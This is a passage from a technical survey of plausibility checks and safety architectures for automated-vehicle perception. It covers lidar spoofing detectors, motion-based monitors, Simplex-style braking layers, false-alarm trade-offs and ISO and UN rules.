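The failure rates discussed so far describe accidental errors, such as those caused by fog. An attacker who wants a vehicle to brake, or to overlook something, can choose the kind of error and when it occurs, for example while a second sensor is impaired. Security researchers took up consistency checks because manipulating one frame or one sensor usually leaves the others unchanged. A false car that suddenly appears eight metres ahead has no earlier positions, and if it exists only in the lidar data, the camera image shows an empty road.

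Checks on the detector's output also don't depend on how the adversary caused the error. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) point out in *That Person Moves Like A Car* that defences which inspect the input for one kind of manipulation have to be replaced when a new kind appears.

### False objects in lidar data

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) compares each reported object with a forecast. A neural network called MotionNet uses 20 earlier frames to predict the class of object in each cell of a ground grid for the current frame. The check then lays the detector's boxes over the grid. If the detector reports a car but MotionNet predicted background for most of the cells under the box, the check raises an alarm.

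They added a false object five to eight metres ahead of the vehicle in 362 nuScenes frames and ran two lidar detectors. The table gives the share of false objects that the check caught, among those that had fooled the detector:

| False object | With PointPillars | With SECOND |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| Pedestrian | 56.9% | 47.5% |
| Cyclist | 95.0% | 45.8% |

You and colleagues attribute the poor results for small objects to MotionNet, which classifies only about 77% of pedestrians and 19% of cyclists correctly. The 95% for cyclists isn't reassuring either, because the check would probably flag most real cyclists too. In unmanipulated frames, MotionNet labelled only about 1% of the cells under PointPillars' nearby cyclist boxes as cyclist.

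Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023) found in *ADoPT* that this check flagged between 16% and 21% of unmanipulated frames. At ten frames a second, that is roughly two false alarms per second.

ADoPT checks lidar points directly, without using bounding boxes. It moves the points from the last ten frames to their expected current positions, adds the points from the new frame, and groups neighbouring points into clusters. A real object's cluster contains both old and new points, so a cluster with only new points is suspicious. ADoPT caught between 95% and 98% of false objects made of many points, including pedestrians, and flagged 4.5% of unmanipulated frames. It caught 85.4% of false cars made of few points, and flagged 9.3% of unmanipulated frames.

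These rates are probably optimistic. Cho and colleagues used different clustering thresholds for the two cases and reported the results of the best ones, but a vehicle can't know which case to expect. ADoPT also took 2.1 seconds per frame, during which a vehicle at 20 metres per second travels 42 metres. A faster version took 0.7 seconds per frame and kept about 87% of the accuracy.

Such rates may not hold outside the original test, as results for an older check, CARLO, show. Like the energy-based checker, CARLO examines a single frame for physical plausibility. It tests whether a reported object blocks the laser beams as a solid one would. You et al. quote a detection rate of 94.5% for it. When Cho et al. ran it on their data, it flagged 48% to 54% of the manipulated frames and about 47% of the clean ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

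Both temporal checks were tested against false objects that lasted a single frame. A three-of-five rule would reject all of them, although the checks can raise an alarm earlier. False objects that persist are the harder case, which You et al. leave to future work. Their threat model assumes the adversary knows the check fully, but the false objects in their test were not designed to exploit that knowledge.

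Cho and colleagues expect ADoPT to handle longer manipulations by deleting the false points immediately, so they never become part of the history. They haven't tested this, and because ADoPT takes 2.1 seconds to process a frame, about twenty more frames would arrive before the first deletion.

### Does the motion fit the class?

PercepGuard, a monitor developed by Man and colleagues, checks whether an object's movement fits its label. For example, if the detector labels an object directly ahead as a person, but its bounding box hardly changes while the vehicle is driving at 60 kilometres per hour, the object is almost certainly a car.

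PercepGuard feeds the position, height and width of an object's box in successive images to a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a summary of what came before. From these numbers alone, the network classifies the object's movement as that of a car, bus, truck, bicycle or pedestrian. PercepGuard raises an alarm if this class differs from the detector's label.

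Five images are enough for a decision. Man and colleagues say this takes 0.17 seconds with a camera that records 30 images a second. But their recordings had only five images a second, so five images spanned 0.8 seconds. Objects would move about a fifth as far in 0.17 seconds, so the decision could well be less reliable.

PercepGuard wrongly flagged 5% of unmanipulated objects in BDD100K, a public collection of American driving videos, and 8% in the CARLA simulator. At a rate of 5%, a scene with 20 objects would produce one false alarm on average. A version trained only in the simulator wrongly flagged 17% of the objects in the real videos.

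The researchers then manipulated images so that the detector would label a car as a person. They also tested an adaptive adversary, who knows the monitor in full and tries to deceive it together with the detector. The last four rows of the table are for a version of PercepGuard that also receives the vehicle's own speed and its speed relative to the object:

| Adversary | Data | Manipulations detected |
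|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the monitor | BDD100K | 99.6–100% |
| Adaptive, alters 0.2% of the image | BDD100K | 98.7% |
| Adaptive, alters 2% of the image | BDD100K | 85.7% |
| Adaptive, alters over half of the image | BDD100K | 42.4% |
| Adaptive, controls the camera data | CARLA | 99.4% |
| Adaptive, controls camera and lidar data | CARLA | 97.9% |
| Adaptive, controls camera and speed data | CARLA | 85.3% |
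| Adaptive, controls all three | CARLA | 72.7% |

Nothing in the monitor changed between the first row and the fourth, but detection fell from nearly 100% to 42%. In the fourth row, 88% of the manipulations fooled the detector, so about 51% of all attempts fooled the detector and escaped the monitor too. (The paper prints 62.7%, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

The speed data seem to help a great deal, since they make it harder to pass off a car as a pedestrian. However, Man and colleagues compare 85.7% on real videos with 99.4% in a simulator, so part of the improvement may come from using simulated data. The benefit also depends on the adversary not controlling the speed sensor. Man and colleagues consider the case in the last row extremely difficult to carry out because it requires detailed knowledge of three systems and precise timing.

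In tests with real vehicles, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 manipulations. Both failures occurred at about 2 miles per hour, when a car moves much like a pedestrian. PercepGuard caught all the adaptive manipulations in these tests, but they were all of the smallest size. On recorded videos, it also detected about 99% of adaptive manipulations of that size. Man and colleagues argue that larger ones would need very expensive equipment.

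Another group's result is less favourable. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a competing defence, tested PercepGuard on 147 manipulated sequences and reported an F1 score of 0.781. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect monitor scores 1. With equal numbers of manipulated and clean sequences, 99% detection and 5% false alarms would give about 0.97. The competing defence scored only slightly better than PercepGuard, between 0.812 and 0.834.

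In *VOGUES*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) present a later defence from much the same team as PercepGuard. They report that adaptive adversaries needed manipulations 30 times stronger than those in earlier research on deceiving object trackers. This may be more useful than a detection rate because it indicates how much harder the defence makes an attack.

These checks don't help if the adversary makes an object disappear from the detector's output. PercepGuard then has no boxes to examine, and You et al. expect their check to fail too if the object is hidden from the start. Man et al. suggest comparing the camera's output with a lidar's, assuming the adversary doesn't control both.

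### A perfect score in simulation

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, February 2026) combines both kinds of comparison in one neural network. The network receives images from three cameras with overlapping views, at the current time step and the one before. One part of the network relates the three views to each other, and another relates the two time steps. The network then labels the input as clean or as manipulated in one of three ways: blurring, distortion with coloured stripes, or the addition of false objects.

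On 4,450 test samples from CARLA, AD² detected every manipulation and raised no false alarms, taking 0.16 milliseconds per sample. But only 1,780 of the samples were clean, so the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.17%, or one false alarm every half minute at 20 frames a second.

It isn't clear how much of this success comes from checking consistency. The correct label depends only on the current images, so a clean frame after a manipulated one counts as clean and the reverse order counts as manipulated, although both pairs contain the same break between frames. AD² must therefore rely on either a conflict between the cameras or the typical look of a manipulated image in the current frame. It had learned that look in training, because the test used the same three kinds of manipulation on a different route. CyberDet, an older program designed for image classification,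 reached 98.1% accuracy on the same test, which suggests that appearance matters a lot.

Sahu and colleagues state that their adversaries knew nothing about AD². They expect adaptive manipulation to be difficult because it would require very precise signals, and leave it to future work.

Their experiments also show why fast detection matters. They ran two driving networks, Transfuser and Interfuser, that turn sensor data directly into steering and braking. When they manipulated the images about twice a second, Transfuser's driving score fell from 100 to between 22 and 60. Interfuser scored 74 without manipulation and 100 under one of the manipulations, so chance seems to play a large part in results from this single route.

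### Which sensor to believe

A monitor that has detected a conflict still has to determine which sensor is reliable. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, from October 2026, tested five networks that combine camera and radar data, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distance. The researchers applied eight manipulations to the camera images and three to the radar data, altering one sensor at a time.

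Camera manipulations did severe damage even at moderate strength, while radar manipulations did much less, especially to object detection. The researchers attribute this to the networks' reliance on the camera. Many of the networks filter out radar returns that don't fit the camera's predictions, or give them less weight. This protects against false radar data, but when the camera is wrong, it may also suppress the radar returns that would reveal the error. A separate monitor should therefore receive the radar returns before the network filters them.

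To measure a conflict, the study suggests dividing the difference between two distance estimates by the sum of their uncertainties. If the camera network puts a car at 40 metres, give or take 3, and the radar puts it at 25 metres, give or take 0.5, the result is

|40 − 25| / (3 + 0.5) ≈ 4.3.

The value doesn't show whether the radar or the camera is wrong, but temporal prediction may. If the earlier frames and the vehicle's own movement suggest a distance of 25.4 metres, the radar differs from that prediction by 0.4 metres and the camera by 14.6, so the camera is more likely to be wrong. The system could then reduce the camera's influence or, in a severe case, rely mainly on the radar.

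The researchers call temporal prediction an optional extension, and they tested neither it nor the rest of the proposed defence. Because the prediction comes from earlier combined data, an error present from the beginning would already be part of it and could make the correct sensor look wrong. The researchers recommend that future tests use manipulations absent from the system's training and measure whether the system shifts its reliance away from the correct sensor. AD²'s evaluation did not include manipulations absent from training.

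### Random errors and chosen errors

An adversary who knows what a monitor compares can try to cause errors that stay consistent across frames or agree across sensors. This may be difficult, but the monitor has no other evidence, so if the manipulated data agree in every comparison it makes, it has no basis for raising an alarm.

Every such comparison also relies on clocks. Deliberately false timestamps, like an accidental delay, could cause alarms about correct detections or hide a real conflict. Man and colleagues assume that the vehicle's own hardware and software are trustworthy, which would have to include its clocks.

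A detection rate measured on random errors is an average over the errors that happened to occur. Suppose that 95% of a detector's errors are of a kind that the monitor catches 99% of the time, and the other 5% are of a kind that it catches 10% of the time. Its overall recall is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.95.

Against an adversary who can produce the second kind, recall is 10%, however rare that kind is in ordinary traffic. Similarly, showing that a camera and a radar hardly ever fail together by accident doesn't limit how often someone can make them fail together on purpose. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes additional sensors as helpful against random attacks but ineffective against an intentional attack on a particular sensor that the adversary knows.

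Adversaries can also try again. If the monitor detects 85.7% of the manipulations that fool the detector, and each attempt is independent, the probability that at least one of ten gets through is

1 − 0.857¹⁰ ≈ 0.79.

Man and colleagues suggest making the monitor harder to predict, for instance by varying the camera's direction or focal length, but they haven't tested this. Measuring the detection rate under attack requires tests in which someone who knows the check tries to defeat it. More test driving wouldn't measure this rate, because it samples only accidental errors. Results from such adversarial tests are reported for only two of the defences described here, PercepGuard and VOGUES.

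## How are the checks combined with the learned function in a safety architecture?

Most of the monitors described so far only raise an alarm. On the road, some component has to respond to the alarm by changing how the vehicle drives, and that component must still work when the detector has failed. Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019), in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, name three ways to make an automated vehicle dependable: fusing information from several sources, monitoring the system at run time, and diverse redundancy, in which different algorithms each cover the whole path from sensing to actuation. Engineers can build a plausibility check into any of these, but what the check can achieve depends heavily on which one they use.

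### Checks inside sensor fusion

The least expensive place for a check is the software that merges the sensors' results. It works in four steps:

1. Each sensor's software produces a list of objects.
2. The fusion software converts the lists to a common time and coordinate frame, and matches objects that lie within each other's gates.
3. It raises the existence probability of an object that several sensors or several successive frames confirm, and lowers it for the others.
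4. It passes on only the objects whose probability exceeds a threshold.

This needs good calibration, synchronised clocks and an estimate of how reliable each sensor is. It doesn't require an extra computer or changes to the planner.

The main weakness, as with Dempster's rule, is that the planner receives no information about the conflict between sensors. If only the camera reports a pedestrian, the fusion software might assign the pedestrian a probability of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, it would then omit the pedestrian from its output to the planner. The software could also report the conflict, but the planner would then need a rule for using that information.

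The check is also part of the primary channel, so a software crash or a wrong calibration value disables the check along with the rest of the channel. Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic Redundancy*, see a further problem in making the same software keep the ride smooth and prevent collisions. They attribute several real crashes partly to this mix of goals.

### A separate monitor beside the primary channel

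A separate monitor receives the detector's object list and its own copy of the lidar or radar returns. It compares the two, decides whether any conflict matters for the planned path, and if so sends an alarm to a component that can act on it. The alarm should include the position and kind of conflict, because a planner can do little with an alarm that only reports a problem.

The primary channel has to make its intermediate results available for the checks. This is the only mandatory requirement that Bansal and colleagues place on the complex side of the system, and they note that two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, already meet it.

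A monitor can also crash, and it then sends no alarms, which looks the same as a drive without errors. Engineers therefore usually have the monitor send a regular "still running" signal, and the vehicle treats a missing signal as an alarm.

A monitor of this kind relies on the primary channel to respond to its alarms. If the planner has frozen, nothing slows the vehicle down, even when the alarm is accurate.

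Some designs, such as *Certified Control* (2021), check the planned action instead of the object list. As Bansal and colleagues describe it, a monitor compares the main system's proposed action with sensor data and intervenes only if the two are inconsistent. This avoids some needless interventions. For example, if the detector misses a parked car that the planned path avoids anyway, the monitor allows the action because it is still safe. However, the monitor can't start until the planner has finished. The main system must also supply evidence for each action, called a certificate, and a mistake in preparing it can trigger an override of a safe action.

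### Simplex, doer and checker

Engineers were supervising complex functions with simple ones long before neural networks were used in road vehicles. Lui Sha, who co-wrote *Synergistic Redundancy*, pioneered the approach for control systems as the Simplex architecture. In Simplex, a high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a decision module switches to a simple controller that can keep the system safe when it approaches an unsafe state. The pattern is used for aircraft stability control, among other things.

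The decision module must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. For example, a vehicle driving at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, with brakes that achieve 7.5 m/s², needs 20² / (2 × 7.5) = 26.7 metres to stop. The simple controller can still prevent the collision at a distance of 30 metres, but not at 25. The decision module therefore has to check at every moment whether the simple controller could still bring the vehicle to safety, with some allowance for delay.

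In the related doer/checker pattern, the doer performs the task and the checker only permits or blocks the result. If the checker blocks everything while the vehicle is moving, nothing controls the vehicle, so the design needs another component that can bring it to a stop. In Simplex, the simple controller does this.

Neither pattern transfers easily to driving. A simple controller that could take over the whole task would have to follow lanes, give way and find a place to stop, and according to Bansal and colleagues, nobody has built one without essentially duplicating the complex software. They therefore require the simple controller only to bring the vehicle to a safe state, not to complete the journey.

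### A second channel that can brake

Synergistic Redundancy divides the vehicle's software into a mission layer, which corresponds to the primary channel, and a safety layer. The safety layer contains no neural network. It finds obstacles with Depth Clustering, a geometric method that groups neighbouring lidar points, and compares them with the mission layer's object list. If the mission layer has missed an obstacle the vehicle could hit, the safety layer overrides its commands and brakes.

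The purpose of the simple method is a guarantee. For the simulated lidar in the experiments, the method always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ 0.037·x − 0.034 (both in metres).

The rear of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high, therefore comes with guaranteed detection within 21.2 metres. Subtracting a safety margin leaves a distance D in which the vehicle must be able to stop. With a deceleration a and a delay L between measurement and braking, the highest safe speed is

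v = −a·L + √((a·L)² + 2·a·D).

Bansal and colleagues use a = 7.5 m/s², a margin of 0.1 metres and a delay of 0.01 seconds, which gives 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 kilometres per hour.

The delay looks far too short. In their own measurements, the safety layer's obstacle detection alone took up to 0.038 seconds, and a real vehicle also has to wait for the lidar sweep and the brakes. The table repeats the calculation with half a second:

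| Obstacle | Height | Guaranteed detection within | Safe speed, delay 0.01 s | Safe speed, delay 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box on the road | 0.3 m | 9.0 m | 11.5 m/s | 8.4 m/s |
| Rear of a saloon car | 0.75 m | 21.2 m | 17.7 m/s | 14.4 m/s |
| Child | 1.0 m | 27.9 m | 20.4 m/s | 17.0 m/s |
| Adult | 1.7 m | 46.9 m | 26.4 m/s | 23.0 m/s |

The guarantee holds only if obstacles are too wide to fit between neighbouring beams and every beam that hits something solid produces a return, which are the two conditions for trusting a missing return. The obstacle must also be farther away than the point where the lowest beam meets the ground, which is 6.7 metres for the roof lidar in Waymo's recordings, so closer obstacles need another sensor. The design also assumes that messages between the layers arrive on time and without loss, and it doesn't cover an adversary who manipulates the lidar.

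Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a simulator, with Apollo 5.0 as the mission layer and a stationary vehicle as the obstacle. They combined eight initial speeds, from 5 to 40 metres per second, with ten initial distances, from 10 to 100 metres, and ran every combination ten times. To simulate a miss, they had the safety layer treat the obstacle as one that Apollo had overlooked. At initial speeds up to 17.71 metres per second, the outcomes matched those of a vehicle that braked fully from the first moment, which is the best any system could do. Some of these runs still ended in collisions because the vehicle started too close to the obstacle. At 15 metres per second, for example, a vehicle needs 15 metres to stop, so it cannot avoid an obstacle 10 metres away.

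The experiment shows that the braking works once the safety layer has registered a miss. It gives little evidence of how reliably the layer would register a real network's misses, because the researchers inserted that result by hand. They also ran both layers on one computer and report no false-alarm rate.

The safety layer releases the brakes if the mission layer detects the obstacle after all, even when a collision follows. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the vehicle. Hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another car, and obstacle detection alone isn't enough to make that choice. The guarantee therefore covers obstacles that the mission layer misses, but not bad decisions about obstacles it detects.

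### When may the simple side use the network's results?

A safety channel that can only stop the vehicle will stop it too often. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce unnecessary stops by letting the safety layer use the network's lane detection. The safety layer brakes for an obstacle the network missed in the vehicle's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores any farther away.

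A test in the CARLA simulator used a stationary obstacle and a network that always missed it. When the obstacle was in the vehicle's lane, the network alone collided in every run, and both versions of the safety layer prevented every collision. When the obstacle was near the lane but not in the way, the older version, Perception Simplex, finished the route in only one of ten runs because it kept making emergency stops. The newer version, which uses lane information, finished seven of ten. All ten runs repeated one scenario, so the 70% completion rate applies only to that scenario.

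Using a network's output in the safety layer breaks an old rule, because that simpler layer is meant to work without relying on the untrusted component. Bansal and colleagues allow it only if the borrowed function and the supervised one are independent, with neither passing information to the other. They exclude anything the detector depends on, such as a shared preprocessing step, because an error there could cause errors in both the detector and the safety layer.

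The permission still has a cost if lane and obstacle detection fail at the same time. Let a lane error by itself cause a dangerous action with probability 0.5, and let an uncorrected miss do so with probability 0.8. Let the lane error also mislead the safety layer with probability 0.5. The probability of a dangerous action is then

- 0.5 with a safety layer that doesn't use lanes;
- 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7 with one that does;
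- 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 without a safety layer.

Bansal and colleagues treat this case as outside the guarantee, which assumes correct lanes. How much this exclusion matters depends on how often lane and obstacle detection fail together. In their experiment, both came from TransFuser++, a single end-to-end network with the same camera and lidar inputs. A low sun or an unfamiliar road could easily make both outputs wrong, even though neither is an input to the other. Their definition of independence therefore seems too weak to support an estimate of the remaining risk.

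The safety layer can also send the planner the location of the overlooked obstacle and request a new plan instead of braking at once. It then brakes only if the new plan is unsafe. In a separate simulation with a planner that could use this information, the vehicle completed 29 of 39 runs.

### One missed pedestrian, from the lidar return to the brakes

Suppose a vehicle is driving at 12 metres per second (43 kilometres per hour) towards an adult standing in its lane, and the detector never reports her. The lidar method is certain to detect her from about 47 metres, so the safety layer finds the error before an emergency stop is needed. The vehicle needs 1.6 seconds to stop from this speed. If the safety layer classifies a miss as critical once the vehicle would reach the obstacle within that time at its present speed, this miss becomes critical at 19.2 metres. Until then, the safety layer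 only reports the miss to the mission layer, which can examine that part of the image again.

The detector keeps missing her. The first lidar return inside the critical distance comes at 18 metres:

| Event | Time | Distance to the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| A laser beam returns from her | 0 s | 18.0 m |
| The lidar completes its sweep | 0.10 s | 16.8 m |
| The safety layer has grouped her points into an obstacle | 0.14 s | 16.3 m |
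| The detector's list for the same moment arrives without her | 0.23 s | 15.2 m |
| The comparison is complete and the brake command goes out | 0.24 s | 15.1 m |
| The brakes take full effect | 0.44 s | 12.7 m |
| The vehicle stands still | 2.04 s | 3.1 m |

The computing times are the worst cases Bansal and colleagues measured in 2022. The sweep time and the 0.2 seconds for the brakes are assumptions.

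The safety layer spends most of the computing time waiting for the detector. It has its own result after 0.14 seconds, but it can't determine that the detector missed the pedestrian until it receives the detector's list. A practical design needs a deadline after which it treats a list that hasn't arrived as empty. Otherwise, a frozen detector would block the channel meant to replace it.

If she walks into the lane from behind a van when the vehicle is 10 metres away, the same chain of events ends in a collision, because the vehicle travels 5.3 metres before the brakes take effect and would then need another 9.6 metres to stop.

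### What can the vehicle do after an alarm?

An emergency stop is one possible response, and for most alarms it is the wrong one.

The mildest response is to correct the object list. If lidar returns show an obstacle that the detector missed, the monitor can add a box there and mark it as unclassified. The planner then steers or brakes as it would for any other object. This works well for misses but is dangerous for ghosts (false detections), because removing an object that turns out to be real creates a miss. A cautious monitor therefore adds missed objects but doesn't remove doubtful ones.

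For a doubtful position or speed, the planner can assume the worst value that the evidence allows, as Buerkle and colleagues suggested in 2021. Suppose the vehicle follows a car at 15 metres per second with a gap of 12 metres. The detector also reports 15 metres per second for the car ahead, but the monitor finds that anything from 10 to 15 would fit the measurements. Both cars can brake at 7 m/s², and the vehicle needs half a second to react. If the car ahead drives at speed u, the gap needed to avoid a collision is

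15 × 0.5 + 15² / 14 − u² / 14.

At the reported speed this comes to 7.5 metres, so the vehicle could keep its distance. At 10 metres per second it comes to 16.4 metres, so the vehicle should drop back. The correction is gentle enough that passengers would hardly notice it if the alarm was false.

Slowing down is suitable when the monitor's evidence weakens. Haze and fog shorten the lidar's range, which also shortens the distance within which the safety layer can guarantee anything. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb in which the safe speed falls to about a third in haze and a tenth in dense fog. This is stricter than necessary for their simulated lidar. Under their formula, a range of 100 metres in clear air falls to 10 metres in haze, and a vehicle can stop within 10 metres from about 12 metres per second. The rule of thumb would limit it to a third of 17.71 metres per second, which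 is less than 6.

If slowing down isn't enough, the vehicle can make a minimal-risk stop, which means ending the journey somewhere reasonably safe, such as the side of the road. Bansal and colleagues reserve this for when the lidar guarantee has lapsed but the safety layer has found no critical miss. Pulling over requires lane changes and a view of the traffic behind, which only the mission layer can provide. If the mission layer is at fault, the vehicle can only brake in its lane, which exposes the passengers to a different danger on a motorway.

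### What false alarms cost

A vehicle that tracks 30 objects at ten frames a second makes 1.08 million checks an hour. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of correct detections, it raises about 1,080 false alarms an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds. Passengers would not accept a vehicle that braked for each one. If every alarm triggered an emergency stop, limiting false stops to one in 1,000 hours would require at most about one false alarm in a billion checks.

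Unwarranted braking is already a problem in ordinary cars. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into an estimated 416,000 Tesla cars after drivers filed 354 complaints in nine months about sudden braking with driver assistance switched on. These complaints are not confirmed faults and do not give a rate per kilometre, but they concern a much simpler function than automated driving, and drivers could override it with the accelerator.

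The obvious way to reduce the number is to ignore conflicts that don't matter. If only one object in thirty is in the vehicle's path, 36 of the 1,080 false alarms remain. The monitor can then wait for confirmation and act only if the same alarm recurs in several consecutive frames. How much this helps depends on whether false alarms repeat. The last column below assumes that each false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame, and counts an unbroken series as one alarm:

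| Consecutive frames required | Added delay | Extra distance at 20 m/s | False alarms if independent | False alarms if half continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 0 m | 36 an hour | 18 an hour |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 2 m | 1 in 28 hours | 9 an hour |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 4 m | 1 in 28,000 hours | 4.5 an hour |
| 5 | 0.4 s | 8 m | practically none | 1.1 an hour |

Conflicts caused by sensor noise may be nearly independent from one frame to the next, but a low branch or a slightly rotated lidar causes the same conflict frame after frame. In those cases the monitor needs other evidence, such as a radar measurement or the height of the returns.

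Confirmation takes time that the pedestrian in the example may not have. Waiting for two more frames would shorten the remaining 3.1 metres to 0.7, and if the system waited one second, the car would hit her at 11.5 metres per second, with the brakes barely applied. Uber's software also waited one second, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of the Tempe crash. It suppressed emergency braking for that long after detecting a dangerous situation, because the company was worried about false alarms. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact.

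A graded response reduces this conflict. The vehicle can brake lightly, for example at 2 m/s², while the monitor waits for confirmation. If the alarm disappears after 0.2 seconds, the vehicle has slowed by 0.4 metres per second. If the alarm was right, the light braking has recovered about 0.7 of the 2.4 metres that the wait adds to the stopping distance. The policy of releasing the throttle for obstacles in neighbouring lanes follows the same principle, because a response to a less certain or less urgent danger should disrupt driving less if it turns out to be unnecessary.

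### What independence requires

A monitor is useful only if it keeps working when the primary channel fails, so engineers have to look for everything the two share.

The monitor's software should use a different method from the detector's and share as little code with it as possible, because a second copy of the same program repeats its errors. The monitor's timing matters as much as its results. If the detector occupies the processor for half a second, a monitor on the same processor may respond half a second late, even though its code is correct.

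Bansal and colleagues list three degrees of separation between the two layers, which can run on separate computers, on separate groups of processor cores in one computer, or in separate virtual machines. Separate computers give the strongest protection, since a defective memory chip or an overheated circuit board affects only one of them. Virtual machines cost less, but both layers then rely on the same hardware and on the software that divides it.

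Shared power supplies are easy to overlook. If one fuse supplies the main computer, the monitor and the lidar, a single short circuit disables the computer along with the equipment meant to detect its failure. A channel that can command braking must be able to do so without the primary channel's power supply, so the brake controller and the wiring between them must also work without it.

Sensors are the most expensive part to duplicate. A safety layer that uses the same lidar as the detector will still catch a network that misinterprets good data, but not a lidar that has slipped out of position or stopped returning points in one direction. Bansal and colleagues exclude sensor failures from their 2026 guarantee for this reason and leave them to other mechanisms. Shared clocks and calibration files create the same dependence even when the sensors are separate.

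Full separation would double the cost of the vehicle's electronics, but a light monitor is small enough to run on an inexpensive embedded computer, so a manufacturer can afford a separate one, or even two. The monitor is also much easier to qualify (show to be fit for a safety task), because a reviewer can trace every line of a program that groups lidar points and compares them with boxes. If someone changes the cell size or the number of laser beams, the reviewer can calculate the effect on the detection distance, whereas the effect of a change to a neural network can only be found by testing it again.

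### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the general safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken wire or a programming error. It assigns each safety goal a level from A to D according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether the people involved could avert it. Higher levels require stricter development and testing. Its software part lists plausibility checks and external monitoring among the mechanisms for detecting errors.

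The standard also lets engineers split a requirement between two elements if they are sufficiently independent. In the extreme case, a level D requirement goes entirely to a monitor, and the complex function needs only ordinary quality management. This is attractive for a neural network that nobody can verify line by line. But the monitor must then meet the level D requirement by itself, and a check that catches 90% of misses doesn't. A monitor that can apply the brakes also adds new requirements, because unwarranted braking is itself a hazard.

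Bansal and colleagues write that certification standards prohibit the use of unverifiable network outputs in a safety layer. In ISO 26262, this prohibition follows from the rule that a less strictly developed element must not interfere with a more strictly developed one. The standard does not state the prohibition explicitly for neural networks, and there is some room to argue about what counts as interference.

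A detector can miss a pedestrian in an unusual costume even when nothing in it is broken. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers this kind of failure, in which the function works as designed but the design isn't good enough. It requires manufacturers to look for triggering conditions, such as fog or a rare type of vehicle, to reduce the resulting risk, and to show by testing that the remaining risk is acceptable in both known and unknown situations. A plausibility check is one way to reduce the risk. This standard is the more relevant of the two for most neural network errors, and coverage figures for faults such as broken wires don't apply to it.

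ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to artificial intelligence. It covers requirements for training data, design measures such as redundancy and monitoring, and the argument that the whole system is safe enough. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO uses before a topic is ready for a full standard. None of the three documents prescribes a particular check or a minimum recall, so the manufacturer chooses the measure and has to justify the choice.

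### The UN rules at the end of 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum approved what UN News calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Countries voted on the same rules under two treaties (The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). Under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no such mutual recognition.

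The vote didn't bring the rules into force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of the draft regulation on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them, or at least 13 of the 62, object within six months. That period ends on 30 January 2027, so no vehicle can have an approval under the regulation at the end of 2026. Under the 1998 agreement, each country still has to write the rules into its own law, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

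The central requirement of the draft global regulation, quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, is that the system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Fixed tests play a smaller part than in traditional vehicle rules. In the session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explains that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), validation must combine simulation, test tracks and real roads.

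For plausibility checks, this probably means that a manufacturer will have to convince an assessor that its monitor works as described in the safety case, rather than pass a standard monitor test. How demanding that is will depend partly on guidance that was still a draft when it was due to go before the responsible UN working party in September (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

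### What a safety case may claim

In their 2017 work on safety cases, Burton and colleagues claimed only that plausibility checks may mitigate spontaneous errors in individual frames. Given later evidence, a manufacturer can claim more, provided the manufacturer specifies the error, the conditions and the response.

"The monitor detects perception errors" is too broad to support. A claim like the following is narrow enough to test: in clear air, at up to 12 metres per second, the vehicle stops before an adult who is standing in its lane and whom the detector has missed, if she was visible to the lidar from at least 18 metres. It breaks down into parts that need different kinds of evidence:

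| Part of the claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The lidar method detects the pedestrian | Geometric analysis of the beams, confirmed with dummies on a test track |
| The comparison recognises the miss | Recordings of real misses by this detector, counted as separate events |
| The vehicle brakes in time | Worst-case computing times on the actual hardware, and braking tests |
| The monitor works when the primary channel fails | Analysis of shared parts, and tests that freeze the network or cut its power |
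| The conditions hold | A test that the vehicle notices fog or lidar faults and slows down |
| False braking is rare | Long drives on ordinary roads with the monitor active |

The false-braking rate takes the most driving to verify. To show with 95% confidence that false braking happens less than once per 1,000 hours, a fleet has to drive about 3,000 hours without any false braking.

The safety case may also use the monitor to lower the estimated rate of dangerous misses. If the detector overlooks one pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor catches 90% of these misses, the two together miss one pedestrian in 10,000. This calculation is valid only if the 90% was measured on the detector's own misses, in the conditions where the vehicle will drive. Recall measured on all pedestrians, or on errors that researchers added to correct data, can be much higher, because the pedestrians whom the detector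 misses are often hard for the lidar to detect too.

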